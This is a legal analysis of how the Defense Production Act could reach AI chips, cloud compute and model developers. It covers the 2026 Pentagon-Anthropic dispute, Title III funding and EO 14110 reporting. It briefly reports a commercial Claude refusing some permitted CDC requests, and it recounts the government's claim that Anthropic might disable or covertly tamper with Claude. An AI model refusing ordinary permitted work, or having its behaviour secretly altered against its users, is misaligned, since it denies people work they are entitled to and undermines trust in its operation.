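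Whether computing time is a material or a service matters because section 101(b), which requires a finding of scarcity before the government controls a market, mentions only a "material". If computing time is a service, the government could argue that it may control the whole cloud market without that finding. It has a good textual argument, since Congress listed materials, services and facilities in one subsection and only materials in the next. A cloud company could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary to the use" of a product, and that computing time is how customers use chips. It would also be odd for Congress to protect companies that buy chips but not those that rent them. A cautious administration would make the required findings even if it considered computing time a service.

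The government could fairly easily make the scarcity finding for the newest AI chips, which developers often reserve years ahead and military AI programs also need. The finding would be harder to make for older chips, which are easier to rent.

The hardship finding looks difficult to make in peacetime, because the Pentagon's need for AI chips seems small compared with the commercial supply and a few rated orders could probably meet it. The finding would be easier to make if the military decided to train its own frontier models on several large clusters. It would also be easier if a war cut off chips from Taiwan, because the military would need more compute while the supply of new chips shrank.

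### A fifth of the example cluster

If the example cluster's 100,000 chips run all year, they provide 876 million chip-hours. A 20% set-aside would reserve about 175 million of them, which Commerce could take as 20,000 chips for the whole year or the entire cluster for 73 days. The developer would much prefer the first option, because losing the entire cluster would stop both its training and its service to users.

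Suppose Commerce reserves the 20,000 chips, and the developer normally uses 60% of the cluster for training and 40% to answer users' requests.

| Use (million chip-hours a year) | Before the set-aside | If the developer protects its users | If it protects training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 525.6 | 350.4 | 525.6 |
| Answering users | 350.4 | 350.4 | 175.2 |
| Set-aside | 0 | 175.2 | 175.2 |

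The developer can take the loss from its training capacity, which falls by a third and stretches a 90-day training run to 135 days, or from the capacity that serves its users, which falls by half.

The cloud company's loss depends on how much of the reserved time the government and its contractors buy. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that time is worth $438 million a year. If rated orders fill all of it, the cloud company earns about what the developer would have paid. If they fill only half, the company could lose $219 million a year, because the developer would presumably stop paying for time it cannot use. Section 707 should protect the cloud company from the developer's claim for damages, but it does not require the government to pay for idle chips, though the Constitution might.

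Commerce would also have trouble taking all 175 million hours from one site, because its rules require an equitable distribution among suppliers. If ten cloud companies each had a cluster this size, an equal split would take 2% of each cluster's hours, or about 17.5 million, which would barely affect the developer. A 20% set-aside at all ten would reserve 1.75 billion hours, as much as two clusters provide in a year, and Commerce would have to identify defense programs that needed that much.

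A set-aside might also end if the Act expires on December 11, because the reserved hours are not under contract until someone places a rated order for them.

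## Compelled contracts and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

Most rated orders go to companies that already sell what the government wants and are willing to sell it. Section 101 also lets the president impose compelled contracts, which are defense contracts that a company accepts only because it is ordered to. The government can clearly use this power to buy ordinary steel from a steel mill. It is much less clear whether the government can order a company to make a product it does not already make, or to sell on terms it does not offer any customer.

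### Products and terms a company does not offer

The Act's wording gives the government a decent argument that it can require a company to make a product the company does not sell. The test is whether the company is "capable" of performing the contract, and most manufacturers are capable of making things they do not sell. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act this way. In March 2020 President Trump told Health and Human Services to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a small ventilator company and did not sue, so no court ruled on whether the Act allowed this.

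Baker thinks the text does not require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. He argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted that. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, adds that the major questions doctrine supports this narrow reading. Under that doctrine, courts distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording.

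Commerce's rule on refusals, 15 CFR 700.13(c), lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. That exception strongly suggests that Commerce believes it can order a company to accept such a contract. But the rule does not settle whether the Act allows this, because Commerce cannot give itself a power that Congress withheld.

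In the example cluster, the cloud company would face this question if its standard terms banned weapons work. It already sells chip-hours, but the Pentagon would be requesting them on terms no other customer gets. The developer has more at stake because its terms of use may be its only control over a model that runs on someone else's machines.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first AI company to be publicly threatened with a compelled contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations,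 but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded draft contract language by email.

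Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

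### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon argued that the law and the military chain of command should decide how the United States fights. If a supplier forbids certain uses, a commander may not know whether a tool will be available when needed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news article about a later appeals ruling. WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in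 autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic defended its limits partly on technical grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Anthropic treated the limits as a matter of principle too, saying that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

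If both sides meant what they said, neither wanted these uses in early 2026, and they disagreed about whether the government should be able to allow them later without Anthropic's consent. The Pentagon wanted to rely on the law and its own policies, which the government can change on its own, while Anthropic wanted the limits written into a contract.

### A ban in place of an order

On February 27, the administration excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

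That last order could have done more damage to Anthropic's compute than a priority order or an allocation. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are both major Pentagon contractors and Anthropic's cloud providers. If the two companies had obeyed Hegseth's words literally, Anthropic would have lost the machines it needs to train and run Claude. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this part of the order.

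The ban also involved some compulsion. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Trump did not name a law. The Defense Production Act would have been an obvious candidate, but Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which seem to be the limits Anthropic had wanted. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the published wording may tie those limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. If so, the government can change them.

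### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two laws. 10 U.S.C. 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, to include manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, the first in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

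In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it proper notice. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but government lawyers had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

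The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the military. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever.

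Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law did not cover a contractor that openly and honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. No settlement had been announced by early December 2026. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from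 its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott still stands.

Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude, because the government never issued an order. The answer would depend on what an order required.

### The same model, sooner

The mildest order would have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for access to the Claude models it already sells. The government would almost certainly win a dispute over such an order. Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and IT services, and Anthropic could not argue that access to Claude is a product it doesn't normally supply. The order would leave less computing power for other customers. If the developer in the example cluster uses 40,000 chips to answer users and a rated order needs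 4,000, everyone else shares the remaining 36,000.

Anthropic's best objection would be that national defense did not require the rating. The company could also insist on its regular terms, including the usage policy. A rated order would therefore have done little for Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and wanted different terms.

### The same model without usage restrictions

Hegseth's threat most likely meant an order for the existing model without the two limits. The government would argue that this was not a new product, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same. The facts in Lin's ruling help that argument, because the limits were purely contractual and Anthropic would not have had to write code to remove them.

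Anthropic would reply that it sells a service with conditions attached, and that it offers Claude to no one without these two. It could also rely on its right to refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. The government might answer that the terms were not very regular, because Anthropic had already relaxed its policy for military customers. However, the two limits had been in the military policy from the start, so they are about as well established as terms in this young market can be.

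The government could try to get past that objection in two ways. The Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order despite its usual right to refuse. Hegseth could not do this alone, though he and the commerce secretary answer to the same president. The government could also invoke the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein considers the case contested but thinks the breadth of this language arguably favors the government.

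The allocation route looks weaker because Commerce's current rules reserve it for shortages that rated orders cannot properly fix. Claude was not in short supply at the Pentagon, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Commerce could rewrite its rules, but probably not in the three days between the meeting and the deadline.

Even if the government won, it might get less than it expected. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block forbidden uses, so the order would mainly have removed the risk of a breach of contract. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

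### A retrained model

The most demanding order would have required Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. It could also argue that another version of Claude would be a variation on a service Anthropic already performs, since the company makes dedicated models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers.

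Anthropic would have a much better case against an order to retrain its model than in a dispute over contract terms. A retrained model behaves differently, and the company has never sold one trained to assist with the two uses it prohibits. If Baker is right, the Act does not clearly authorize an order for such a product. The order would also be hard to enforce. The engineers who know how to do the work could resign, and a court would struggle to tell whether a model performed badly because of sabotage, half-hearted work or an honest failure.

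In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing software to weaken the phone's security. It relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it wanted. In California another magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before an appeal could settle the question.

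Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion. That seems right, but the Apple cases still help Anthropic a little. They suggest that judges distinguish between making a company hand over something it has and making it build something it considers harmful. The FBI also wanted a single tool for a particular phone, whereas the Pentagon would have to either make Anthropic repeat the work for every new version of Claude or accept a model that fell further behind its rivals each year.

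Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model involves editorial choices about what it will say, and that an order to remove its guardrails would compel the company to express values it rejects. This argument has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media platforms about which posts to show are protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that protection extends to decisions made by algorithms.

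The government's best reply is probably that a model's output on a classified network is not Anthropic's speech to the public. Officers who ask the model to analyze drone footage would not take its answers as the company's opinions. The claim looks stronger for a public chatbot that discusses politics than for a military model that identifies targets. It might also be stronger if officials ordered the change because they disliked the company's views, which Lin found was their motive for banning the company.

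Neither court decided whether training a model is itself a form of speech. Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and she did not rule on Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

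### What the threat achieved

Rozenshtein argued the day after the meeting that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior. Baker had made a similar point about the Act in general. Willful disobedience of a formal order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, as the legal researcher Charlie Bullock suggested. A judge might respond within days and might rule against the government. Officials avoided that risk by only threatening to use the Act, and the legal uncertainty continued to work in their favor.

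But the threat failed with Anthropic, which refused two days later. It kept refusing after the ban, even though it estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. It had made its main concessions earlier, in the ordinary contract talks. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before February 24, at least for unclassified work, so their agreement is poor evidence that the threat worked.

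The ban may have influenced other companies more. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The next developer to receive an ultimatum will know that the government is willing to carry out at least part of the threat.

Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense, and three days later declared Anthropic a danger to national security. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the two claims could not both be true, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the earlier threat as evidence that the government's stated security concern was not genuine.

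Part of this criticism goes too far. A buyer can both depend on a supplier and distrust it, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. If the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might withhold Claude for some missions, it could sensibly try to compel the company first and replace it if that failed. Endrias and Rozenshtein themselves accept that the government had a real argument about reliability.

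The criticism is much stronger against the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. Someone who believed that would not want to force the company to supply more of the software, or to leave it on military networks for another six months. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

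## Public money and ownership stakes under Title III

A company can decline Title III money for expanding production, but it risks prosecution if it refuses a rated order. Accepting the money can still give the government some control, because the funding may come with conditions, a claim on the company's property or an ownership stake.

### Loan guarantees and loans

Under section 301, the government can guarantee a private loan to a defense contractor, a provider of critical infrastructure or another business whose output is needed for national defense. If the borrower defaults, the government pays the lender. Before guaranteeing a loan, the government must ordinarily determine that the loan supports something essential to national defense, that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms without the guarantee, that the borrower will probably repay, and that a guarantee is the most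 cost-effective, expedient and practical option. The borrower must also provide security worth at least 20% of the loan.

Under section 302, the government lends the money itself, but only if private lenders will not do so on reasonable terms. Amazon and Microsoft could hardly qualify, since they can borrow cheaply, but a young cloud company might.

The U.S. Code requires similar determinations for loans, but oddly only during a national emergency, which is when it doesn't require them for guarantees. Some national emergency is nearly always in force, so on a literal reading officials can usually skip the determinations for guarantees but not for loans.

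Before the government can make or guarantee loans under Title III, Congress must appropriate money for the expected cost to the government and cap the total amount of loans and guarantees. The expected cost is much smaller than the loan. If officials expected to lose 10% of what they lent, an appropriation of $100 million would support $1 billion of loans.

### Purchases, subsidies and government-owned equipment

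Section 303 gives the government more flexible tools. It may buy an industrial resource or critical technology item, or commit to buy it later, for its own use or for resale. These contracts can last up to 10 years. The government may also pay for "the development of production capabilities", which could mean a grant toward a new factory. Another clause covers moving emerging technologies rapidly from commercial research to defense applications, a description that fits military AI well.

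The section's express subsidy power is narrower. It mainly helps high-cost domestic producers of raw or unprocessed materials, so it suits a copper mine better than a data center.

Section 303(e) lets the government install its own equipment in private plants. In the example cluster, it could buy 10,000 chips, put them in the cloud company's building and still own them. It could later sell or transfer them to the company. This would give the government its own compute without taking anyone's property, but it would need the cloud company's cooperation.

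Before signing a contract under section 303(a), the president must personally determine three things in writing:

- the item is essential to national defense;
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without government action;
- the chosen support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical option.

The president must also notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee of the shortfall. If total support for that shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must wait 30 days after notifying the committees and obtain an act of Congress. Loans and guarantees above $50 million require the notice and the 30-day wait, but not an act of Congress.

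The $50 million limit applies to the whole shortfall, not to each project, so it is very low for computer chips. Congress has raised it before for radiation-hardened electronics, which satellites and nuclear weapons need, to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003.

The president can waive all the requirements in section 303(a) during a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Presidents do this fairly often, according to the Congressional Research Service. A waiver removes Congress's chance to stop a deal in advance, but a separate provision in the U.S. Code still requires a report and briefing to Congress on each Title III action, including its financial terms, within 30 days.

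A waiver also does not provide funding. Title III spending comes mainly from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the secretary of defense manages. At the end of each fiscal year, the fund may carry over no more than $750 million, not counting money that Congress appropriated that year or that the government has already committed. Anything above that limit goes back to the Treasury. If the fund held $2 billion of uncommitted money from earlier years on September 30, it would have to return $1.25 billion.

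### How money can bring control

Sections 302 and 303 let the president set the terms and conditions that he or she considers necessary. A loan to a cloud company could require it to reserve a tenth of its chips for the military. A grant to an AI developer could require it to accept "any lawful use" of its models, which Anthropic refused to do in 2026. The developer could turn down the grant, but refusing would be harder once it had planned around government money.

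Loans can also lead to ownership. Suppose the government lends a small cloud company $500 million against its chips and the company defaults. The government could then claim the chips as a creditor, without relying on a requisition law. However, other lenders might have a stronger claim, because the Act does not give the government's loan priority. AI chips also lose value quickly, so they may be worth much less than the unpaid debt.

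The clearest example of government ownership under Title III is the Department of Defense's stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth mining company. In July 2025 the company announced that the department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department in line to become its largest shareholder. The company told investors that the department was acting under section 303.

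MP Materials also announced that the Pentagon had guaranteed it a minimum price for its main rare earth product for 10 years and would ensure buyers for all the magnets from a planned new factory. The guaranteed purchases may give the Pentagon more influence than its shares, because a factory that depends on one customer for all its sales can rarely refuse that customer's requests.

As the Congressional Research Service points out, section 303 does not explicitly authorize the government to buy shares. It lets the government buy industrial resources and critical technology items, and stock is neither. The government's better argument is that buying new shares gives the company money to expand production, which section 303 allows the government to support. That argument would be much weaker if the government bought existing shares of a cloud company on the stock market, because the money would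 go to the previous shareholders instead of paying for chips.

The government took its best-known recent stakes under legal authorities other than Title III. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and from a related program for secure military chips. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

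In U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The government got the share for free in June 2025 through the foreign-investment review under section 721 of the Act, not through Title III. The share gives it more direct control over U.S. Steel than its $8.9 billion investment gives it over Intel, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings.

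### The energy actions of 2026

The Trump administration has used Title III heavily for energy, which data centers also need. This began with an executive order in March. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* says the order gave the Energy Department authority over contracts for energy needs under Title I, while Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the authority as the power to offer financial incentives. The order may have done both. In September, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

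The Title I role could affect a data center waiting for transformers, because the Energy Department's rated orders could take priority over the cloud company's.

On April 20 Trump signed five determinations under section 303, covering the electric grid, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum. In the grid memorandum (White House, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2026), he found that the country's "aging and constrained" grid was a growing threat to national defense. The memorandum covers transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the materials and tools needed to make them.

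A separate White House memorandum on large-scale energy is much vaguer. It covers "energy and energy-related infrastructure", including site preparation, permitting, financing to reduce early risks, and "enabling infrastructure". The Federation of American Scientists calls it an apparent catch-all for other projects the administration wants to support.

Neither memorandum mentions data centers, AI or chips. Both could still help data centers indirectly, since a new transmission line can serve a data center. The words "enabling infrastructure" might cover a substation or power plant built beside the example cluster, but they would be hard to apply to the chips, because a cluster uses energy and does not help supply it.

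Both memoranda waive paragraphs (1) to (6) of section 303(a), which removes the $50 million limit. Paragraph (1) also lists what the president may do under the section. There seems to be only a weak argument that waiving this list allows support in any form, because the president's power to act comes from the same paragraph.

The memoranda do not order companies to do anything, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* explains. They allow the Energy Department to offer support. By late October the department had announced these projects:

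| Project | Maximum support |
|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Constitution natural gas pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| More gasoline and diesel production | $150 million |

The two coal items come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, and the transmission and pipeline figures come from Roll Call. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported the fuel money on October 23. The administration had also announced support for expanding an oil refinery in Texas without naming an amount, and the $150 million may include that support.

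The amounts in the table total $742 million. Roll Call traces the energy money to $1 billion that Congress provided for the Act in a July 2025 budget law. The Federation of American Scientists thought that the MP Materials deal might have used some of the same money. If all $400 million for that deal had come from the $1 billion, only $600 million would have remained, which is less than the table's total. So the Pentagon probably used other funds for at least part of the deal, or some energy projects will receive less than the maximum.

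The transmission project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, nearly enough to power two example clusters. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to the Act's money for the grid as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, argues that equipment is only part of the problem in supplying data centers with power. In the regional electricity market that covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers, about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Some may never be built, which would leave power lines and plants unused, and no institution has authority over both the wholesale and retail sides of who should pay for them. New York's governor has paused new hyperscale data centers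 for a year, partly over this risk. Title III can pay for a transformer, but it does not determine how states divide grid costs or let the president override a state's pause.

### What Title III could buy in compute

Title III has much less money than the companies that build AI data centers spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, a total of up to about $595 billion, or $1.6 billion a day. The table compares this spending with several sums available or proposed under the Act, and shows how many AI chips each sum would buy at $35,000 apiece.

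| Money under the Act | Amount | AI chips | Time in which the three companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the fund may carry over | $750 million | 21,000 | 11 hours |
| July 2025 budget law | $1 billion | 29,000 | 15 hours |
| Appropriations since fiscal 2020, at least | $13.1 billion | 374,000 | 8 days |
| Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 | $30.4 billion | 869,000 | 19 days |

The 2027 request would cover the chips for more than eight example clusters, but not the buildings or power. However, the Pentagon wants $18.8 billion of the request for chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions. Congress would also have to provide $30 billion of the total through a separate budget reconciliation bill, according to the Federation of American Scientists. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap funding law bars the Pentagon from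 starting new production or raising production rates above 2026 levels.

The government could rent computing time instead. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the example cluster costs $6 million a day, so $750 million would pay for 125 days. A 10-year commitment to buy all its output would cost $21.9 billion. If the government promised to buy only the hours that nobody else wanted, the possible cost would still count under the Act as money already committed from the fund, even if the government never had to pay it.

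The government also could not buy a sizeable stake in the largest companies with this money. The MP Materials deal worked because the company was fairly small. In a cloud company worth $2 trillion, $400 million would buy 0.02% of the shares, and the full $30.4 billion would buy about 1.5%.

Title III could do more for AI by paying to relieve a shortage that delays everyone. For example, AI chips need advanced packaging, which connects the processor to its memory, and most of that work happens in Asia. In March 2023 President Biden made a section 303 determination for advanced packaging and printed circuit boards. A few hundred million dollars could help start a packaging plant but would barely change the number of chips Amazon buys.

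### The case against the subsidies

The 2026 projects give some support to Grabow's complaint that presidents use the Act to subsidize industries they favor. Roll Call noted that the department announced the pipeline money two weeks before the midterm elections beside a Republican congressman in a very close race, and the transmission money beside another Republican with a potentially vulnerable seat. Vice President Vance announced the refinery support in Texas while campaigning for a Senate candidate. The timing does not prove that politics decided the awards, since the administration had favored fossil fuels all along.

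Well-meaning officials may also choose badly. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon offices responsible for the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to evaluate many projects. These offices would have to judge whether a new chip company's design was likely to work, which is hard even for specialist investors.

Supporters reply that markets sometimes fail to provide what national defense requires. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Act can correct such failures and make new factories less risky to build. A transformer manufacturer may not expand if it fears that demand will fall before the new plant pays for itself, and a government purchase commitment reduces that risk. The same reasoning applies to rare earth producers, which have to compete with dominant Chinese suppliers.

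This reply is convincing for transformers, rare earths and perhaps chip packaging, but much less so for AI data centers, which private companies are already building about as fast as they can get chips and electricity. If the government paid for another cluster, it would mostly compete with those companies for the same chips and push up the price. It would have a better reason to pay if the military needed something that commercial customers did not want, such as a highly secure cluster for classified work.

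## Reporting duties and company agreements under Title VII

Officials need to know who has the chips and what they use them for before placing a rated order, planning an allocation or deciding which shortage to spend money on. Title VII lets the government demand this information. It also lets officials bring competing companies together to work on a defense problem and gives those companies some protection from antitrust law.

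### What officials can demand under section 705

Under section 705's broad terms, the president may issue subpoenas, inspect premises, require reports, make companies keep records and question people under oath. Any such demand must be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act, but the president has discretion to decide whether it is. Officials don't need to suspect anyone of breaking a rule, because the section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

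The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, uses this power to survey industries. Most surveys cover employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, according to the bureau in the Federal Register (2024). Other agencies, such as the Pentagon and NASA, request the surveys. In November 2026, the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry, Newsroom America reported.

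The section requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, and to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. A willful violation carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as defying a rated order. H.R. 7688, the pending House bill, would raise the fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also bar the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information.

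If a company requests confidential treatment for its answers, officials may not publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. The rule probably does not stop agencies from sharing answers with each other, since the bureau runs many surveys for other agencies, so the Pentagon may be able to read what a cloud company tells Commerce.

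### What the 2023 order required

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

The developers' duty covered "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to report:

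- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could replicate itself.

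Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report much less: its existence, location and computing power. In the example, the cloud company would have described the machines and the developer its model.

A separate part of the order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for many US sanctions, rather than the Defense Production Act.

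### When the example cluster would have to report

The order set temporary thresholds and required Commerce to update them. The developers' duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The owners' duty applied to any cluster in a single data center that had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

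Suppose each chip in the example cluster can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. The 100,000 chips can then perform 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second, so the cluster just reaches the threshold.

Chips run below their top speed in training, partly because they wait for data from each other. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It therefore needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the training threshold. If the developer used only 60,000 of the chips for training, it would need about 48 days. A biological model trained on the whole cluster would reach its lower threshold in about 42 minutes.

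The two thresholds could apply separately. A cluster of 30,000 such chips was too small for its owner to report, but a developer that trained a model on it for more than 97 days would have to report the model. The order also did not specify how precise the operations counted toward the cluster threshold had to be. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips could meet the threshold if an official counted 8-bit operations.

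### The survey, the proposed rule and the repeal

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. The first results may therefore have been hard to compare.

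In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. Companies would notify it of training runs and new clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

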